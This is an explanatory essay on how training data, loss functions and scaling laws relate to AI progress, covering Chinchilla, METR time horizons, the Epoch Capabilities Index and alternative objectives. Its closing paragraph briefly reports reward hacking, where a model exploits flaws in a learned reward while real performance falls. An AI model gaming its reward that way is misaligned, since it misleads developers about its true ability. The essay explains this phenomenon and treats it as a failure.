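# Training data and training objectives as causes of faster AI progress

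## Training data, loss functions and measures of progress

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers give it a very large collection of text, called the training data, and a formula that scores its predictions. An automatic procedure, rather than a person writing rules by hand, then adjusts the program to improve the score. The formula is called the training objective, or loss function, and the number it yields is the loss. Many forecasts attribute the fast improvement of these systems to more and better data and to better ways of defining and reducing the loss. Whether these changes also make progress speed up is a separate and harder question, and the answer depends on what a loss is and how people measure progress.

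### How a language model learns

Software first cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words. Three English words come to about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The model is a long calculation that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

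Training then repeats one small cycle. The model produces its probabilities for a batch of text, and the objective scores them against the tokens that really came next. Backpropagation, a method from calculus, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. Finally the optimiser, the procedure that changes the parameters, moves each of them a little way downhill:

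new value = old value − step size × gradient

Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam, for years the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to set the size of the step. Muon, a newer optimiser, updates a whole matrix of parameters at a time. After each update, training moves on to the next batch, and a large run repeats this loop a very large number of times.

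The standard score for language models is cross-entropy. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into a cup". A model that gave "cup" a probability of 0.25 after the preceding words has a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If more training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, while a probability of 0.01 would give 4.61, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8 on each token. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens of held-out text, which they keep out of the training data because a model can lower its loss on familiar text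 simply by memorising it.

The average loss never reaches zero, because writers are partly unpredictable. Suppose that people follow those words with "cup" half the time and "mug" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives "cup" 0.9 and "mug" 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, which averages 1.20. The true probabilities give the lowest possible average, so the loss can't fall below 0.69 nats. Researchers call this minimum the irreducible loss, and no amount of data can remove it.

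### Three meanings of "improving the loss function"

The phrase "improving the loss function" can refer to three different changes: adding training data, changing the optimizer, or changing the loss function itself. A developer might add more sentences about tea, cups and mugs, which raises the probability of "cup" from 0.25 to 0.5. Or the developer might keep the same text and switch from Adam to Muon, hoping to reach a loss of 0.69 in fewer steps. Both of these changes lower the value of the loss function without changing its formula.

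Replacing the objective, by contrast, changes the formula itself. One alternative is to hide words in the middle of a passage and train the model to restore them. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model a task and rewards it when an automatic check finds the answer correct. A model trained this way may become much better at mathematics while its cross-entropy on ordinary prose stays the same or gets slightly worse.

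The claim that new training objectives made AI progress faster is about the effect of replacing one objective with another. A better optimiser is not evidence for this claim, and neither is a falling loss curve, because values under different objectives are not on the same scale. An average reward of 0.6 can mean that 60% of attempts passed the check, while a cross-entropy of 0.6 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.55. The hidden-word objective looks closer to ordinary prediction, but the model can use the words on both sides of the gap. This makes the task easier, so the loss can be lower even if the model is no more skilled.

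Even when researchers use the same formula, they can't fairly compare losses measured on different texts. Computer code and legal boilerplate are more repetitive than novels, so a mediocre model can have a lower loss on code than an excellent one has on fiction. The average loss per token also depends on how the software splits the text into tokens. Suppose a model gives "teacup" a probability of 0.25 as a single token, which is a loss of 1.39 nats. If the word is instead split into "tea" and "cup", and the model gives each part a probability of 0.5, the total loss is still 1.39 nats, but the average per token halves to 0.69, even though the model is no better. Researchers can avoid this second problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, but that doesn't make losses on different texts comparable.

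### Stages of training, and what they cost

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training covers everything afterwards. When developers fine-tune a model on sample answers during post-training, they usually still minimise next-token cross-entropy, but on different text that generally amounts to less than 1% of the pretraining data. The objective changes when they use reinforcement learning.

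A rule of thumb gives the cost of pretraining. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the computing power needed, or compute, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

in single arithmetic operations. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the gradient takes roughly four more. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Our World in Data gives a useful yardstick here: one high-end graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090 running flat out for a year, completes about 1.1 × 10²¹. The example run would keep that card busy for some 530 years. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For those, N should count only the active ones.)

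A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from N, D or C. Developers can use it to estimate a large run's loss from the results of small runs.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Public forecasters began to treat these quantities as the "inputs" to AI progress. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), an article in TIME magazine, was an early and clear statement of this view for general readers. It argues that compute, data and algorithms drive progress predictably, contrary to the common picture of science as a series of unforeseeable insights. "Algorithms" here means whatever lets a developer get the same result with less compute or less data. The article starts with the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, which needed about 700,000 operations and six data points to learn whether a card was marked on the left or the right. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023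 model, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, told Henshall that the turn came around 2010, and that until then people had commonly expected diminishing returns from bigger models.

Our World in Data gave a similar account in January 2025, but its three components were data, parameters and compute, with algorithms left out. The omission is deliberate, since the article's thesis is that building larger systems has mattered more than scientific breakthroughs. Only two of the three components are independent, because the 6ND rule fixes compute once parameters and data are given. The article's own growth rates roughly fit the rule. Since 2010, parameters have doubled about every year and training data every nine to ten months, which together would multiply compute by almost five a year. The article reports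 that compute has doubled every six months, which multiplies it by four a year.

The two articles are not independent sources, since Our World in Data takes its data from Epoch AI and Henshall relies on Epoch AI's director. Neither list can show whether data or new objectives caused the progress. The TIME list includes better optimisers and new objectives under "algorithms", along with every improvement in model design. The later list, from Our World in Data, leaves all of these out.

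### Two measures of capability

Loss is a poor way to compare models with different objectives, texts or tokens, so people who track progress mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI estimates that the best models reach nearly full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can no longer tell them apart. A benchmark that is too hard can't tell models apart either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable.

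Their remedy was to stitch many benchmarks into one scale, and it became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from educational testing, where item response theory allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different papers. If one model has scores on an easy benchmark and a middling one, and another model has scores on the middling one and a hard one, the shared benchmark ties all of them together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

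expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (no longer compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

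The fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once from the table of scores. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, which is a strength here because it means that any trend over time in the index was not assumed in advance.

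The index's weak point is that it rates each model with a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge cannot really capture what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, so the index will overrate some of them. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new scores arrive, so a model's value can shift a little even if the model hasn't changed.

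METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, went about it differently and took its unit from human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, more than 800 attempts in all, and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had to estimate. Then they ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted an S-shaped curve:

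chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The symbol σ stands for the same S-curve as in the ECI, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets the steepness, and the fitted number h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With natural logarithms and β set to 1, a model with a 60-minute horizon would have an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 33% chance on a two-hour one. The two measures are similar, but difficulty is inferred from models' scores in the ECI, whereas METR uses the time humans take.

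Much of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects common misunderstandings of the result. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes several times faster. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can do any two-hour job. The human times are those of a capable newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues.

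Long time horizons are measured less reliably than short ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that estimating a model's ability requires both tasks it can solve and tasks it cannot, and that there were few tasks left that the strongest models could not solve. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of these. In March METR (2026) cautioned that errors in the human times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

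Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The round added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's staff then score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

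### Fast progress and accelerating progress

Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, about the rate Kwa and colleagues fitted for 2019 to 2025. Starting from one hour, it reaches two hours after seven months, four after fourteen, eight after twenty-one and sixteen after twenty-eight. Each gain in hours is twice the last, so the curve steepens on a chart with a linear scale, even though the doubling time stays constant. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the same figures form a straight line.

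Acceleration here means a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. For time horizons the scale is logarithmic, so acceleration means a shorter doubling time. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, task lengths would grow about eightfold in a year instead of a little over threefold. For the ECI, acceleration means gaining more points per year than before. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon at the ECI's launch, so the two definitions are reasonably consistent. Under either definition, a constant seven-month doubling time is fast, steady progress.

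Both conventions assume that equal steps on the scale are equally hard to make, but there is good reason to doubt this for time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, their time horizons would double quickly even if their underlying ability were growing no faster than before.

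Growth in training data can sustain rapid progress without accelerating it. If developers double their data every year under a fixed scaling law, and each doubling cuts the part of the loss that more data can remove by the same proportion, progress can look impressive for years. Measured by those proportional cuts, however, it doesn't accelerate. It would accelerate only if the data grew by a larger factor each year than the year before, or if something changed the scaling law itself.

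## The view that more data brings steady gains

Supporters of this view regard the regularity of scaling laws as their best evidence. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that loss falls smoothly and predictably as the model or the dataset grows, across many orders of magnitude. On this account, progress doesn't require a new idea, because developers can add text and computing power and use small, cheap runs to forecast roughly how much better the next model will predict text.

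### The first measurements

Statisticians have long expected error to fall as examples accumulate. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran what they believed was the first broad test of how quickly error falls in practice. They took leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. At each size, they searched for the model that did best on examples kept out of training. The project used about 50 years of graphics processor time.

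In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = k × D^(−b)

Here D is the amount of data, k is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. Every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b), so the results form a straight line on a log-log chart. Theory had suggested an exponent of 0.5 or 1. The measured values were about 0.31 for image recognition, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and only 0.066 for models that predict the next word. The smaller the exponent, the more data it takes to reduce the error. If these trends held, halving the error would take about nine times as many images for image recognition and about 39,000 times as much text for next-word prediction.

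Better methods lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different network designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. Switching the optimiser from plain gradient descent to Adam cut the loss of a model that predicts single characters by about 5% but barely changed the exponent (0.094 against 0.095). Hestness and colleagues reported that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent. They expected the straight line to end at the irreducible loss, but only their toy problems reached that point.

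Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, then studied the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one fairly large network on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. The results fitted

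L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

so each doubling of the data cut the loss by a little over 6%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Nor was the pattern peculiar to the web pages: as the models grew, their loss on books and on Wikipedia fell in parallel.

Returns diminished, however, if a developer enlarged only the model or only the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. They recommended spending most of a growing compute budget on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this approach. Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had 280 billion parameters, over 50% more than GPT-3,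 but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla result

The advice turned out to undervalue data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, and they estimated the answer in three ways:

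- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes on each. The losses formed a valley, because a model that is too small can't capture the patterns in the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

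All three methods indicated that model size and the amount of training text should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the optimiser's step size, which developers normally reduce over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs and had measured some losses partway through, when the steps were still large. Those losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to end at that point, so training on small amounts of data looked less effective than it was. As a result, the estimated best amount of data was too high at small budgets and grew too slowly as budgets rose.

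To test their answer at full scale, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four of the 62 tasks.

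The two models differed in more than size and amount of training data. Chinchilla also used a better version of the Adam optimiser and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and separate tests showed that these changes helped. With four times the text, it was also more likely to have seen some of the test passages before, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its lower loss than on its MMLU and BIG-bench results. The comparison also included only two large training runs. A smaller experiment supports the result, though. At a budget of 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size Hoffmann's method recommended, beat one with 4.7 billion, the size based on Kaplan's method.

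Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a larger one.

### The formula and its constants

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the standard scaling law for language models:

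L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the second as D grows. The exponents α and β set how quickly the terms shrink, and the constants A and B set how large they are at the start. The formula assumes that the model is trained on each token only once.

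In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI checked the constants. They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered 240 of them from the colours of the dots in a published chart, which limits the accuracy of each to about 0.01.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
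| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The published constants fitted the recovered losses badly, partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this mistake. The paper's margin of error for the best split of compute was already a sign of a problem, because justifying such a narrow margin would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

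The re-fit supports the main conclusion of the Chinchilla work. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the paper's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The new constants imply about 20. However, they also leave less to gain from more data, because the data term shrinks faster with the new β and the loss floor is higher.

The form of the equation has also held up fairly well. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula, but in its tests the Chinchilla form explains between 95.4% and 99.8% of the variation in loss. The Chinchilla form is weaker at extrapolation. In one test of predictions far outside the fitted range, its error was about six times the rival's when the formulas were fitted to a sparser set of runs. With the full set, the two errors were nearly equal.

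### A worked example

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published constants give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

The same sum for Gopher is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by about 0.03, but its larger dataset lowers it by about 0.09.

If DeepMind had trained the same model on ten times as much text, the data term would have shrunk by a factor of 10^0.28, or about 1.9, from 0.16 to 0.09, and the loss would have fallen to about 1.86. The typical probability the model gives to the right token would have risen from 14.4% to 15.6%, while a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. Even with unlimited text, this model's loss would not fall below 1.77, because the term for model size would remain.

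With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, ten times the data lowers the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.93. With the published constants, the predicted gain is nearly twice as large.

### Why loss follows a power law

A curve that fits past training runs won't necessarily fit future ones. A good theory of where the power law comes from would give some reason to expect it to continue and show what could change its exponent. Researchers have proposed several such theories, which treat data quite differently.

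Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive a scaling law from the geometry of data. A photograph of a face consists of many thousands of numbers, but faces vary in far fewer ways, such as angle, lighting and age. Real data therefore lie on a surface, or manifold, with fairly few dimensions, d. A larger network can divide this surface into smaller patches and fit each one more closely. With N patches, the width of each shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a simple fit inside a patch shrinks with the square of the width, and the loss with the square of the error, so the loss falls roughly as N^(−4/d). Halving the width of the patches takes twice as many of them in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in twelve.

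Their formula concerns parameters when data are plentiful, but the picture also suggests why extra data help so slowly. New examples have to fill in the same surface, and more text of the same kind doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in artificial problems where they could choose d, and also tested it on image classifiers and small language models. For real language, d is hard to estimate. Chinchilla's α of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 implies about 53. Much of this gap may arise because the 2020 equation has no term for irreducible loss.

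Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it learns in order of how often the training text calls for them. For example, it would learn to close a quotation mark well before it learned the rules of an obscure board game. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so does the total loss from the skills the model hasn't yet learned. A model may learn each skill quite suddenly, but there are so many skills that the average loss falls smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

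This theory offers an intuitive explanation for diminishing returns to data. A model has to see examples of a skill a certain number of times to learn it, so a skill that appears once in a billion tokens takes a thousand times as much text to learn as one that appears once in a million. Models therefore learn common skills first, and each later skill requires more text and improves fewer predictions. The theory also implies that a developer who found text rich in the rarer skills would do better than the ordinary scaling law predicts.

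The evidence for this theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and found, tentatively, that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the measured exponent. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well and usually underestimates the one for training steps, which stand in for data when a model sees each text once. The theory also underestimates the data exponent in the Chinchilla constants. Given an α of 0.34, it predicts a β of about 0.25, but the published β is 0.28 and the re-fitted one is 0.37, so correcting the constants made the match worse. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative, the "domino" model, in which the two exponents are equal, but does not claim that this model fully describes scaling.

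In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) look for the cause inside the model. A language model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, and there are far more concepts than dimensions. The directions therefore must overlap, which is called superposition, and the concepts interfere with one another. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the model's width (m) halves the interference.

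To test this, Liu and colleagues built a toy model that had to store thousands of features in a much smaller space, and adjusted an optimiser setting to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the model stored only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the theory of skills. With strong overlap, the loss fell as 1/m across a wide range of frequency patterns. Four families of openly available language models also showed strong overlap and matched this prediction. A rough calculation agrees with Chinchilla too. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss that falls as 1/m has an exponent of about 0.33 in N.

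Superposition is a good candidate for explaining the term A/N^α, but it does not explain the data term. If superposition is the main cause of the A/N^α term, a different mix of text would change α little.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the newest and most direct theory of the data term. It predicts the term's exponent from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. Roughly, distant words are only faintly related, so a model needs a lot of text to distinguish their relation from chance. With more data, the model can use longer stretches of context, but each extension lowers the loss by less. The formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions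 closely matched the losses of models trained from scratch on TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). Both datasets are tiny compared with those used for commercial models, so it is still uncertain whether the match holds at that scale.

This theory, like those based on geometry and on skills, ties the exponent to the structure of the text. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't change the exponent, but a different kind of text could raise or lower it. None of the theories gives a reason for gains to speed up as data accumulate.

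### Running the law forward

Suppose a developer keeps a model at Chinchilla's size and doubles its training data every eight months, which is close to the historical pace. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, doubling about every six and a half months, while Our World in Data put the doubling time at nine to ten months. At eight months, the data grow by a factor of 2^(12/8) = 2.83 a year. The data term is then multiplied by 2.83^(−0.28) = 0.75 each year, so it shrinks by about a quarter.

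| Year | Tokens (trillions) | Data term | Fall during the year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.163 | – | 1.94 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.122 | 0.041 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.031 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.051 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 253 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 1.81 |

Each year's fall is about three-quarters of the one before. In the fifth year the developer adds more than 160 trillion tokens, but the fall is less than a third of what 2.6 trillion tokens produced in the first year. All of the text would have to be new. The total is about seven times the 36 trillion tokens that Epoch AI lists for Qwen3, a model released by the Chinese company Alibaba in April 2025.

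To keep the loss falling by 0.041 every year, the developer would have to multiply its data by 2.8 in the first year, by 4.4 in the second and by about 13 in the third. In the fourth year no amount of text would be enough, because the whole data term would by then be smaller than 0.041.

Even when measured in percentages, the gains are steady only for the data term. The total reducible loss, which includes the fixed penalty for model size, falls by 17% in the first year and by less than 10% in the fifth. If the number of parameters also grows 2.83-fold a year, the reducible loss falls by about 27% every year, which is the steady progress that supporters of this view describe. But compute would then have to grow eightfold a year, and Our World in Data put the actual trend at fourfold.

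The law by itself therefore predicts steady proportional gains only as long as developers keep multiplying both data and model size. Increasing these inputs by ever larger factors would speed up the gains, but that quickly gets expensive. Better data or methods could also lower the constant B, which would bring a single jump, or raise β, which would make the rate permanently faster. Capability could also respond more than proportionally to loss, so that the last 0.013 in the table makes more difference to what a model can do than the first 0.041. The formula can't show whether this happens, because it predicts only the loss. It also covers only next-token prediction, so it doesn't account for progress from a new training objective.

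## The view that new training objectives sped progress up

Scaling laws hold the training task fixed, but some researchers think the more important recent change was to the task itself. In their view, pretraining kept bringing steady gains, and progress sped up once developers put substantial computing power into a different objective, one that rewards correct answers.

Epoch AI holds a cautious version of this view. On its capabilities index, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It says the change "roughly coincides" with a greater focus on reinforcement learning and with the rise of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before answering. This overlap is weak evidence of a cause, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models only in September 2024, five months after the trend changed.

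The Chinese company DeepSeek has more direct evidence. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that pretrained models already have a large unused potential for reasoning. They argue that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable automatic check of the answers and enough computing power, rather than large collections of human-written solutions. Earlier attempts to improve the objective were more modest and stayed within pretraining.

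### Changing the prediction task

*UL2* (2022), by Tay and colleagues at Google, proposed replacing next-token prediction with a mixture of exercises in which the model restores text deleted from a passage. For example, it might have to supply "the tea" in "She poured ___ into a cup". According to *Birdie* (2024), some exercises remove short stretches, others remove long ones or a large share of the text, and the rest give the model the start of a passage and have it write the continuation. The resulting 20-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-3, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, on a set of language-understanding tasks. But GPT-3 was two years older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

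*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the objective. Google took PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on next-token prediction, and continued its training on the UL2 mixture of objectives, using about 0.1% more compute. The paper claims that the resulting model, U-PaLM, could match the finished PaLM for about half the compute. Since the compute behind leading models was doubling every six months, that saving would equal about half a year of growth, though a developer could make it only once. According to *Birdie*, the UL2 team later put plain next-token prediction back into the mixture. *Birdie* adds that where UL2 failed to beat the standard objective, the differences were usually small.

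Multi-token prediction keeps the text in order but looks further ahead. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens from every position, with a separate output module for each. The loss adds up the cross-entropies:

loss at position t = −ln p(token t+1) − ln p(token t+2) − … − ln p(token t+n)

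After "She poured the tea", a three-token version scores the model on how well it predicts "into", "a" and "cup". If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 0.51 + 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.81, whereas ordinary training would count only the 0.51. Gloeckle and colleagues think next-token prediction makes models good at local patterns but gives too little weight to the few hard choices that determine what comes later.

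For a fair comparison, they removed one layer from the main network for every module they added. They then trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on computer code. The small models did worse with the new objective, but the 13-billion-parameter model solved, in relative terms, 17% more problems on MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval, two sets of short programming tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, predicting four tokens at once raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 22.8% to 24.0% on HumanEval.

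Results on ordinary language were poorer. On six standard tests, models that predicted two tokens did no better than the baseline, and models that predicted four did slightly worse. On school mathematics problems, the two-token model beat the baseline after 200 billion tokens of training but fell behind it after 500 billion. The benefit grew with model size but, at least in mathematics, disappeared with more data. Commercial developers increase both, so it is hard to tell from these experiments what they would gain.

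DeepSeek tried the idea at a larger scale for V3, a model released in December 2024 that learned to predict the next two tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a trial in which the company trained a model of 229 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens, once with the extra prediction and once without. The loss on held-out text hardly changed (0.657 bits per byte against 0.658), but the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 44.5% to 53.7%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is 15 problems. The score on school mathematics rose by less than two points, and the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by about one. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the extra prediction lengthens training, which the trial did not take into account.

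V3 therefore still learned mainly by next-token prediction, and so did DeepSeek's reasoning model of 2025, which started from the same pretrained network. The extra token also lets V3 draft two tokens at a time and write about 1.8 times as fast. It is harder to establish how the strongest models of 2026 learn, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their pretraining objectives. *LightMTP* (2026) cites papers from February and March 2026 on predicting concepts, or summaries of the text to come, instead of single tokens, but this isn't evidence that any deployed model uses these objectives. If a new objective did speed up progress, it was probably one that developers apply after pretraining.

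### From predictions to rewards

Training on human preferences replaced the prediction target with a learned reward. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. Its loss is −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), where σ is the S-curve from the capability formulas, so the loss is small only if the preferred answer scores well above the other. The language model then writes new answers, and training adjusts it to raise their scores. These scores only estimate what people would like, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the estimate, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the reward kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell.

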